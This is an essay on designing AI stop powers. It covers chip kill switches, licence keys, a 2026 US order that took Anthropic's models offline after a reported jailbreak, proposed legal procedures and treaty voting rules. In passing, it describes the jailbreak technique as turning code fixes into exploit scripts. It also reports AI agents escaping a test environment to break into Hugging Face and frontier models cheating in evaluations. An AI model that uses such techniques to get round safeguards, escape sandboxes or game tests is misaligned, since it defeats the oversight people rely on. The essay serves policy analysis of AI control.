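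A halt system also sits dormant, so the Greek case applies to it closely. Designers should install the log and the alarm along with the switch, even if nobody expects to use the switch for years. The intruders in Athens went undetected for months because a tapped phone works normally. The owner of a stopped chip would notice at once, but the alarm has to detect a break-in before anyone uses the switch. The Greek intruders also changed the exchange's software, which they couldn't do to a circuit fixed in the chip at the factory. Petrie's blocks are therefore safer in this respect than his firmware version, although the licence servers would still run ordinary software.

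Salt Typhoon is the American name for a group of hackers linked to the Chinese state. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies. The hackers had stolen call records, listened in on some people in government and politics, and copied information that American police had requested under court orders. Ball cites this intrusion as an argument against controls on chips, because US law had required the telephone companies to provide wiretap access.

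The stolen police requests show that spies want the records of a compulsory access system as well as the access itself. In a licensing system, similar records would show how many chips each company runs and which companies officials have refused. But the hackers also got into ordinary network equipment and took data the companies would have kept anyway, so the case doesn't show that the wiretap law caused the whole breach.

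Telephone interception systems are a weak comparison for a halt system that uses a stop command. Telephone companies run many separate interception systems, while a halt system could keep its keys in five well-guarded places that can stay offline. The comparison is much stronger for a system that uses licences, because the machines that sign them need a constant outside connection.

Like Clipper, the Greek and American systems could expose messages but not halt anything, so they provide little evidence of how often a government would misuse a lawful off switch.

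### The H20 dispute and Nvidia's refusal

The mere suspicion of an off switch has already caused trouble for a chipmaker. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and asked for an explanation and supporting documents. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was "mature".

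Nvidia denied it the next day (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). But by 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

The episode supports the warning that talk of a switch reduces sales. It is weaker evidence of how buyers would treat a switch with a public design and known key holders, since China was objecting to a secret one under American control. Beijing also had other motives. Washington had cut off H20 sales in April and didn't agree to let them resume until July, which gave Chinese buyers a reason to look for another supplier.

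Nvidia replied more fully in early August, in the post that also attacks the Clipper Chip. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. Reber argues that a hardware kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. He notes that Nvidia's processors run in CT scanners and air-traffic radar, and compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

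Petrie's design addresses part of this. It covers AI accelerators, the specialised chips in data centres, so lawmakers could exempt the processors in scanners and radar. An attacker would have to defeat most of a chip's thousands of blocks, so the chip has no single point of failure. The design needn't be secret, and Petrie wants auditors to check it and take apart a sample of finished chips.

But the blocks don't constrain the issuer, and Reber's objection is strongest there. One organisation with all the keys could stop a large share of the world's AI computing, and so could anyone who took control of that organisation. Dividing the keys reduces that danger only to the extent that the holders are independent of one another. Supporters of a halt would say that the parking brake protects people outside the car.

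The two sides also disagree about how much testing should come first. When trade associations demanded proof that location checks work at global scale before any were introduced, the CAIS Action Fund called it a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. That argument works well for location checks, where an error prompts an inquiry, but less well for licences, where an error stops a chip. A government could test licence checks by running them for a year in a mode that records every lapse but stops nothing, then counting how many honest customers would have lost service.

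Nvidia has since given up part of its original position and can no longer argue that control over a chip after its sale belongs to the customer alone. Reber contrasted kill switches with software that customers choose to use, but Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia still called optional in December 2025, will be compulsory for neoclouds abroad. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* adds that the company will check customers' sites after delivery to make sure the chips are still there. None of this lets Nvidia turn a chip off, so it doesn't break its promise about kill switches.

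### Foster's licensing bill

Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, has wanted this kind of switch since before the H20 dispute. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported in May that he planned to have regulators write rules to track exported chips and rules to keep chips from starting up without a proper licence under export controls. Foster thought that blocking startup would be technically harder than tracking, but that it was time to discuss with chipmakers how to do it.

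The Chip Security Act neither requires nor bans a kill switch. It covers only the tracking, so Foster now wants a separate law for the licences. He plans to introduce it early in 2027, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת*.

He has published no text of his plan, and the two accounts of it differ on when a chip would need a valid licence. Infobae reports that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, while ynet describes a valid licence as a condition for operating the chip at all. If chips check only when they start or connect, a training run already under way could continue for months after officials revoked the licence. Stopping it would require repeated checks, as in Petrie's design, but then a broken connection could shut down honest users.

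Foster's licences would also serve a different purpose, enforcing export controls, so the obvious issuer is the Commerce Department, acting alone. Under that 1-of-1 rule, one coerced or careless official could stop every chip that depended on the licences. A single issuer might be tolerable if the system only refused to start chips reported as stolen or smuggled. If Congress later wanted to halt frontier AI with the same licences, it would need several independent signers, but the factory might already have wired the department's key into the chips. Foster's bill should therefore require a key that engineers can later split among new holders, even if the department is the only holder at first.

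## Writing a legal stop power that cannot be aimed at one company

In June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter that forced two of its models offline worldwide. Anthropic's own staff shut them down, so splitting the keys to an off switch would not have helped. A legal stop power works by making the company obey, so the wording of the law has to protect against abuse by specifying what counts as a danger, who must prove it and when the order ends.

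### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with things like cyberattacks.

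Two days later Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Amazon's finding almost certainly prompted the order. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported this in Fortune, and Anthropic also says the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter. Both accounts can be true, since a company's report can lead officials to run their own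 tests. It is less clear whether Amazon or the government acted first. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, cites an anonymous source who says the White House had asked Amazon to test the model.

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which the government did not describe. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

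Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The order applied "until further notice". He threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no basis for the restriction, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick the models would have to come down, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

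Lutnick had used an export law as a shutdown power, though it was poorly suited to that purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he cited a regulation against military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but barred foreigners from every country and named no military-intelligence use. Someone who types a question and reads the answer also probably hasn't received an export, because they never see the model's code or weights. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said that the law didn't require them to. The export-control statute also exempts such decisions from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court.

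Anthropic objected that rival models had the same weakness. It later reported that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws as Fable. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of these flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, supported the company. She said the researchers had asked Fable to "fix this code" and then turned its repairs into test scripts, partly by hand.

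An administration official answered that other models were not a national security threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic had compared what the jailbreak produced with what rival models could produce. But the government was worried about what else the jailbreak might unlock, because the model behind Fable's safeguards was more dangerous than any rival's. Matching results on a few simple flaws do not show what else it could unlock.

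The models came back in stages. According to the US official, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency rejected Anthropic's first fixes as inadequate. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after it had gone offline.

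Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more requests that are harmless. But the government's conditions went beyond this fix. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the letter of 30 June cited Anthropic's commitments to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Anthropic also promised officials early access to some future models and a share of its computing power for testing and research. A company is in a poor position to refuse such terms while its best products are offline.

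### Punishment or a security judgement

Many observers suspected punishment because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use AI models "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the military from using its models and defence contractors from using them on government contracts.

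Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had acted illegally. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that she found officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising them. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter its model to refuse military tasks. The majority said the legal test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge argued that a contractor who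 openly enforces restrictions isn't the kind of risk Congress meant. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The Washington ruling shows the danger of wording a stop power broadly. A company's honest conduct can satisfy the test for using the power, and a court may then uphold the government's action even if another judge has found that officials wanted to punish the company.

The government also intervened against Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the government's request. OpenAI released the model in July. This counts against the idea that officials were interested only in Anthropic. But the government made a request to OpenAI before release, whereas it gave Anthropic an order after release. Officials blame Anthropic for this, saying it refused to fix the problem or pause access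 when they asked. A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

No law obliged either company to agree. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Perez notes that the relevant section expressly withholds authority for mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process. After June, a company has good reason to treat the government's requests as orders.

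There is evidence for both readings. The government says that it tested the model itself, and it lifted the controls after a technical repair. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had also been rebuilding relations with Anthropic since the Pentagon dispute. But the report's title quotes an administration official talking about Anthropic, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might come down to an "attitude fix". The order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, although the jailbreak concerned Fable. Officials may have had a separate reason for including Mythos 5. The White House said they had threatened export controls weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with Chinese Communist Party ties had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without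 any such threat.

The most likely explanation is that officials were really worried about the jailbreak, and that their distrust of Anthropic made the worry worse. They would have had little reason to hold up OpenAI if they only wanted to punish Anthropic. But they should have been able to put a solid security finding in writing. Better evidence could change this judgement.

| Evidence | What would suggest a security judgement | What would suggest punishment |
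|---|---|---|
| The government's test results | Tests dated before the letter that found a serious danger | No tests until after the letter |
| The same tests on rival models | Fable gives an attacker much more help | Rivals give as much help, and officials knew it |
| Internal messages about narrower measures | Officials considered blocking only the risky functions and explained why this wouldn't work | Nobody considered it, or officials discussed the company's politics |
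| Plans for GPT-5.6 | A similar order was ready in case OpenAI refused | Officials would have accepted a refusal |

For the comparison with rivals, thezvi proposes testing whether someone using the jailbreak on Fable could exploit an unrepaired flaw in real software without knowing where to look. The flaw would be one that Mythos can exploit but GPT-5.5 cannot.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for some of this evidence in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026): the technical evaluations behind the order and the results of any tests on other models. The members had to ask afterwards because no law required the officials to produce this record when they issued the order.

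### What India's rules for internet shutdowns show

Many governments already have a standing power to shut down a technology, because they can order telephone companies to cut off the internet. Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Governments usually cite public safety. Access Now found that the shutdowns most often coincided with armed conflict, followed by protests. Some governments also cut the internet to stop pupils from cheating in exams.

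India had 84 of these shutdowns, more than any other democracy, although its rules contain many of the safeguards that lawyers recommend for AI. Normally, only the home secretary of the national government or a state government can order one. In urgent cases a less senior official can do so, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. Every order must give written reasons and can last no more than 15 days. A review committee must examine it within five days. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that governments must publish these orders and can't suspend the internet indefinitely.

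The rules have three weaknesses. The trigger, a "public emergency" or "public safety", can cover almost any protest. The review committees consist of senior officials from the government that ordered the shutdown. And officials can issue a new order when the old one expires, which is how Kashmir went 18 months without fast mobile internet from August 2019.

Governments are more tempted to misuse internet shutdowns than a power to stop a few companies' AI models, because shutdowns silence people in the middle of a political dispute. But India's experience with shutdowns shows that time limits and written reasons do little to prevent misuse when the government reviews its own orders.

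### The four questions in *The Law of Stop*

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, divides any power to stop a technology into four parts:

- **Technical affordances:** what somebody can physically stop, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects.
- **Interruption authority:** who may order the stop, under what conditions, and how others can contest it.
- **Epistemic triggers:** what evidence is enough to justify it.
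- **Epistemic standing:** whose knowledge counts when people decide whether the danger is real.

In June only the technical part was in place, since Anthropic could cut off access within hours. Nobody had settled in advance whether a government department could order this, what evidence it would need, or whether Amazon, Anthropic or CAISI should make the final decision on the model's safety.

Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding rules on stopping an AI system, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when a system may resume. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but in Perez's reading it leaves open who may order a suspension and on what evidence. He found no American AI law that gives anyone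 the power to halt a running system.

He also had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system. When a stop had been possible, people usually lacked the legal authority in cases such as fraud and deepfakes, and the technical ability in cases involving physical harm or AI agents, which act on their own. The database holds only reported incidents, so the percentages may not apply to AI harm in general. Still, they suggest that failed stops are common, and a law written only to prevent another June directive would not solve that problem.

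### The AI Kill Switch Act and better wording

Ted Lieu, who sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, also signed the letter to Lutnick. The table compares the bill, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, with the June directive.

| Question | Directive of 12 June | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop? | Lutnick stated no trigger | A "covered incident" that has already happened |
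| Must officials treat comparable systems alike? | No | No |
| Who gets written reasons? | Nobody | Congress, with no deadline |
| How much notice does the company get? | 90 minutes by telephone, then a letter | None |
| Who reviews the order? | The Commerce Department; the law limits court challenges | The official who issued it, then a federal appeals court with no deadline |
| When may the system resume? | When the Commerce Department decides | The bill doesn't say |
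| Who pays for a wrongful stop? | The company and its customers | The company and its customers |

The bill is an improvement in some ways. It names the official who decides, the Secretary of Homeland Security, and requires action "proportionate" to the incident. The Secretary must consider gradual measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. A company that receives an order must preserve the model and its records, and warn its users where practicable. But the bill lacks most of the protections against selective use.

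**Published triggers.** The bill's triggers are too wide in some places and too narrow in others. One trigger, a "loss-of-control scenario", includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Perez cites British government tests in which every frontier model tried to cheat. If models also cheat in ordinary use, an official could find a covered incident at almost any developer and choose which developer to stop.

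But the Secretary could not act on a danger that has not yet caused an incident, such as a jailbreak that would help attackers shut down a power grid. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the company could argue that the exclusion covers the break-in, even though the agents had escaped from the test environment. The bill does not mention stopping a training run, and it covers only companies that offer their system to others.

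A better trigger would describe a result that testers can reproduce. For example, the law could allow a stop when two government-approved laboratories independently find that a system enables an untrained person to carry out a listed kind of attack that they could not carry out with existing public tools. In an emergency, one laboratory's result or direct evidence of an attack under way would be enough to justify the first few days of a stop. The list of attacks should be public, but the detailed tests can stay secret so that developers don't train their models to pass them.

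A trigger also needs somebody with a duty to act on it. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. People walked past him for more than 20 minutes, and none of them pressed the stop button, though any of them could have. He died ten days later. The law should therefore name an official who must decide whether to order a stop within hours of receiving the evidence, and must record the reasons either way.

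**Equal application.** The law should require regulators to apply the same test to all comparable systems and stop those that fail, even if this stops more models at one company than at another. In 2019 American regulators grounded two Boeing models after two crashes and left other manufacturers' aircraft flying, which was reasonable because those aircraft didn't share the fault.

If an official stopped one company's model, the company could name up to three rival systems it considered comparable. Government testers would then have seven days to try the technique that led to the stop on those systems. The official would have to stop any system that gave an attacker the same help, or explain in writing why it was less dangerous. Almost every model has some jailbreak, so the testers should measure what the jailbreak lets an attacker do. This rule wouldn't delay the original stop, since the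 tests would run while the order was in force.

The Secretary could also avoid equal treatment by changing whom the law covers. The bill initially covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, but requires the Secretary to update both definitions every year. Any change should apply only to orders issued at least six months later, so that nobody can change a definition to target a company that has just become unpopular.

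**Written reasons.** The company should receive the evidence within 24 hours, in enough detail to reproduce the problem. It can't repair a weakness that officials describe only by phone. If part of the evidence is secret, company staff with security clearance and a judge should see it. The reasons should also name anyone whose report prompted the order and state that person's commercial interest in the outcome. In the June case, Anthropic and any reviewing judge would then have known from the start what Amazon and the other callers had said.

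The company should get at least 24 hours to respond before an order takes effect. If the danger is too urgent for that, the official should explain why in the order. The order must also be possible to follow as written. Anthropic could not apply Lutnick's restriction to foreigners alone, so the restriction stopped Americans as well. A law written for AI would let officials order the narrower step they need, such as blocking cybersecurity requests.

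Every stop order should state the test the system must pass before work can resume, and the test must concern the danger that justified the stop. If an approved laboratory confirms that the system passes, the order should end within 48 hours unless a judge extends it. Officials should not be able to demand commitments about future models in exchange for lifting the order. If they want such commitments, they should seek a general rule for all developers.

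**Compensation.** Neither the directive nor the bill provides compensation, so a careless stop costs the government almost nothing. But full compensation might make an official hesitate to order a justified stop against a company as large as Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May. Congress could limit payment to direct costs, such as refunds to customers, and take it from a central fund instead of the department's budget. The fund would pay only if a court found that the evidence had not met the trigger, and would pay nothing to a company that had concealed relevant information.

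### Acting first and proving it within days

The strongest objection to these safeguards is that a court case can take months, while an AI agent can break into a company in hours. The Washington appeals court, which would hear challenges under the AI Kill Switch Act, ruled on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic more than six months after the designation.

Judges don't have to approve a stop before it begins, though. American surveillance law already lets the government act first in an emergency. The Attorney General can start wiretapping a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days, and the wiretap must end if the court refuses. A stop power could work in a similar way:

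1. The responsible official signs an order with a short statement of the evidence. It takes effect at once.
2. The order lapses after 72 hours unless a judge confirms it. The judge hears both sides and asks only whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that the evidence meets the trigger.
3. Confirmation extends the order for up to 14 days. By then the government has to finish the comparison with rival systems.
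4. Three judges hold a full hearing before the 14 days end. To continue the stop, the government must show that the danger probably exists and that a narrower measure wouldn't be enough.
5. If the judges agree, the order continues for up to 60 days. Each renewal needs a new hearing.
6. Officials can't issue a second order on the same evidence after the first has lapsed.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company could therefore remain offline for months without receiving an explanation.

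Under the proposed procedure, Lutnick's order would have lapsed at 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June unless a judge approved it. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department that day. The government would have had the weekend to assemble its evidence. If a judge had confirmed the order that Monday, the full hearing would have been due by 29 June, one day before the government lifted the controls. In a real emergency, the government could have kept Fable offline just as long, but it would have had to put its evidence before a judge twice.

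The gain depends on how carefully judges check. Suppose officials issue ten unjustified orders, each of which would otherwise last 19 days, as the June stop did. Together they would interrupt service for 190 days. If judges let eight lapse after three days and wrongly confirm the other two for the full 19, the total falls to 62 days. If judges always defer to the government, it stays at 190. The surveillance court approves nearly every application, but it normally hears only the government's side. A stopped company already knows about the order, so it can attend the hearing and answer the evidence. The judges should also have a technical adviser who works for neither the government nor an AI company.

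Judges can also make the opposite mistake and release a dangerous system. A model can do lasting harm in a day, for instance by helping someone steal data that nobody can recover. The judge should therefore be able to keep a narrower restriction in place, such as blocking cybersecurity requests, while the government gathers more evidence. The court will need judges on duty at all hours. If a cyberattack has cut off the court, two officials from different departments could extend the order once, for another 72 hours.

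A short stop would also make companies more willing to cooperate. Although thezvi thought the government's case against Fable was nonsense, he said Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked and argued afterwards. Complying first is easier to accept if the law guarantees a hearing within three days. In June, Anthropic did not know how long the models would stay offline or what it would have to do to get them back.

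## Choosing which countries can order, block and end a stop

A judge can lift a stop that a government has wrongly imposed on a company in its own country, but no court at home can help if a foreign government stops the company by withholding licences for its chips. An international system therefore has to protect companies and countries through its voting rules.

### Why control by one country worries the rest

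The United States is in the best position to build a global off switch, because it and its allies control the supply of advanced chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to a book that calls for a halt, notes that only a few firms can make AI chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a key machine for high-end chips. Copying this supply chain would probably take even an advanced country more than a decade, so buyers who distrust an American switch can't easily go elsewhere.

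Most countries also have little computing power of their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres that offer AI chips. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that the rest must either send their data to foreign companies or run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on whatever machines they have. If powerful countries restrict those models without offering an alternative, he expects users to turn to smuggled chips and unmonitored providers. He would accept controls inside chips, but thinks a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) will probably have to oversee them.

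His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls. This shows that people evade restrictions, but not that giving their government a vote would deter them, since smugglers mostly want money. But a government with a vote would have more reason to catch them.

Ansari predicts that other countries will reject any design that gives one state the power to enforce, however good the engineering is. China's reaction to the H20 chip supports this prediction. He also estimates that the concentration of chipmaking, which makes American control possible, could erode between 2032 and 2036. Washington therefore has a reason to share control while it can still get something in return.

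### Four decisions a treaty has to assign

A treaty must say who can send inspectors to a suspicious site, who can order a stop, who can extend it past the first few days, and who can let the stopped company resume work. It must also say what happens when the countries voting on any of these decisions can't agree.

The same voting rule shouldn't cover all four decisions, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Inspections should be easy to order, since a needless one wastes a few days and, with managed access, should expose few secrets. A needless stop does much more harm, and the harm grows every day it continues.

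Continuing a stop and resuming work are separate decisions only if the stop order has no end date. If an order expires after 14 days, the company can resume work on day 15 unless somebody renews the order. With no end date, the company needs a vote to restart, and a country that profits while the company is stopped can try to block that vote.

### How existing councils vote

Three international bodies show what different rules do in practice.

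| Body | What it takes to act | Who can block alone | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 9 of 15 votes and no veto | Any of the five permanent members | Many decisions, and many vetoes that protected allies |
| IAEA Board of Governors | For most decisions, a majority of those voting among 35 members | Nobody | Found North Korea and Iran in breach, but couldn't make them comply |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | One state's request, unless 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members object within 12 hours | Nobody | No request by 2021 |

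The effect of a Security Council veto depends on what happens if no resolution passes. In 2015 the Council set up a team to find out who had used chemical weapons in Syria, but it had to renew the team's mandate regularly. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that April. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal the next month, and the team had to close. By contrast, the sanctions the Council imposed on Iraq in 1990 had no end date and stayed in force until the Council lifted them. The United States could therefore block their removal, and most lasted until after the 2003 invasion.

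The Council deliberately made the return of sanctions on Iran the default. When it agreed to lift them in 2015, it decided that they would return 30 days after a formal complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, the vote to keep the sanctions lifted failed, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the rule did not secure agreement on enforcement.

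The IAEA's majority rule also allows decisions that the accused country then ignores. In February 1993 the Board demanded access to two undeclared sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and two weeks later it announced that it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

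The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it hardest for the accused to block an inspection. The Executive Council can reject a request only if three quarters of all its members consider it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. No state had requested such an inspection by 2021, so nobody knows whether an accused great power would comply with one. Governments may have held back because they feared that the accused would demand an inspection in return, or that inspectors would find nothing and clear a state that was cheating.

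### A worked example with two rival blocs

Suppose a council has nine seats, three for bloc A, three for bloc B and three for countries in neither. A motion needs six votes to pass, and each bloc votes together whatever the evidence. Bloc B accuses a company in bloc A of training a dangerous model and demands a stop.

Requiring the council to approve a stop before it starts favours the accused company, because bloc B then needs the votes of all three unaligned countries, and any one of them can prevent the stop if it doubts the charge. If the stop instead starts unless six members object, bloc A needs all three to block it, so the company is shut down if even one of them believes the charge.

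The next table assumes that unaligned countries vote independently, and that each votes for a stop 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. These numbers are illustrative. The last row excludes both sides from the vote, as the chemical convention does.

| Rule for starting a stop | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of stopping a harmless company |
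|---|---|---|
| Six of nine must approve | 73% | 0.8% |
| It starts unless six of nine object | 99.9% | 49% |
| Both blocs sit out, and two of the other three must approve | 97% | 10% |

The same percentages apply when the council votes on whether to continue a stop. Requiring six members to approve the continuation favours release, because a dangerous system that the council has already stopped then has a 27 per cent chance of being released. If the stop instead continues until six members vote to end it, the rule favours the accuser, because a harmless company has a 49 per cent chance of staying offline.

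A treaty can use different voting rules for starting a stop and for continuing it. A stop could start unless six members object, but lapse after 72 hours unless two of the three unaligned countries vote to continue it. If no country changes its mind between the votes, 97 per cent of real dangers remain stopped beyond 72 hours. A harmless company has a 49 per cent chance of losing three days, but only a 10 per cent chance of losing more.

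This arrangement has two weaknesses. Bloc B could keep making accusations until the three-day stops ruined the company, so the treaty would need to limit the number of requests for a stop and ban repeated requests based on the same evidence. Each bloc would also pressure the three countries that decide, and a small country that depends on one bloc for trade or defence may not stay independent for long.

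### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a full draft of a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives most of the power to an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The Council can act only if both agree. A technical body does the daily work, but either country can veto its decisions.

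The draft assigns the four decisions as follows:

- **Inspecting:** Any member state can request a challenge inspection, but both Council members must approve it. The host then has 24 hours to grant access. Each country faces at most 20 such inspections a year.
- **Stopping:** Training runs above 10^24 operations are banned. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 can't start until an American and a Chinese inspector at the site have both approved them in writing. The technical body can pause a run that shows worrying signs.
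- **Continuing:** In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it.
- **Resuming:** A paused run can restart when the technical body considers it safe. Either country can veto that decision. Ending the whole halt requires both to agree.

These defaults mostly favour caution, since either country can prevent a medium-sized run or keep the halt in place. The inspection rule does the opposite, because Scher and colleagues modelled it on the Chemical Weapons Convention but let the accused country vote. If the United States suspected a secret data centre in China, China could veto the inspection. Both countries would still have their spies and the technical body's full records, but those records may contain nothing about a hidden site.

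A blocked inspection could be dangerous under this draft, because any member with credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions". These include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. They are meant to be a last resort, and the Council reviews them afterwards, but a finding against the United States or China would need that country's own vote.

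A fixed quota would work better here than excluding both sides from the vote, which would leave a two-member council with no voters. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's nuclear forces without needing a council's approval. MIRI's limit of 20 could become a similar right, so that neither country could veto an inspection until the other had used up its quota.

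### Votes that chips would enforce

Aarne and Petrie consider a system in which countries sign rules that chips enforce automatically. In their basic version, a small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, must all sign any new rule. Requiring every signature protects against abuse, but it lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be. In an emergency, a single approver could block a new rule that would stop its own companies.

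The chips also lock if nobody renews the rules in time. If every approver had to sign a renewal, any one of them could threaten to shut down the world's AI chips unless the others met its demands. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules. With three blocs, though, any two could still make the same threat against the third by refusing to sign.

Letting any one approver extend the rules would remove this threat but make cheating easier. A government could publicly sign a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for chips in a hidden data centre. One possible remedy is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting rules, but nobody has yet worked out the details.

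The paper describes two nearly opposite arrangements for operating licences. In one, a chip can run with a licence from any one of several major states, so it stops only if all of them refuse. That makes wrongful stops rare, but a dangerous company needs only one friendly government to keep running. In the other, each bloc can disable much of its rivals' computing. Countries that are behind in AI could use this to make the leaders slow down or share their technology, but they could also use it for blackmail over trade or territory.

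### Objections and replies

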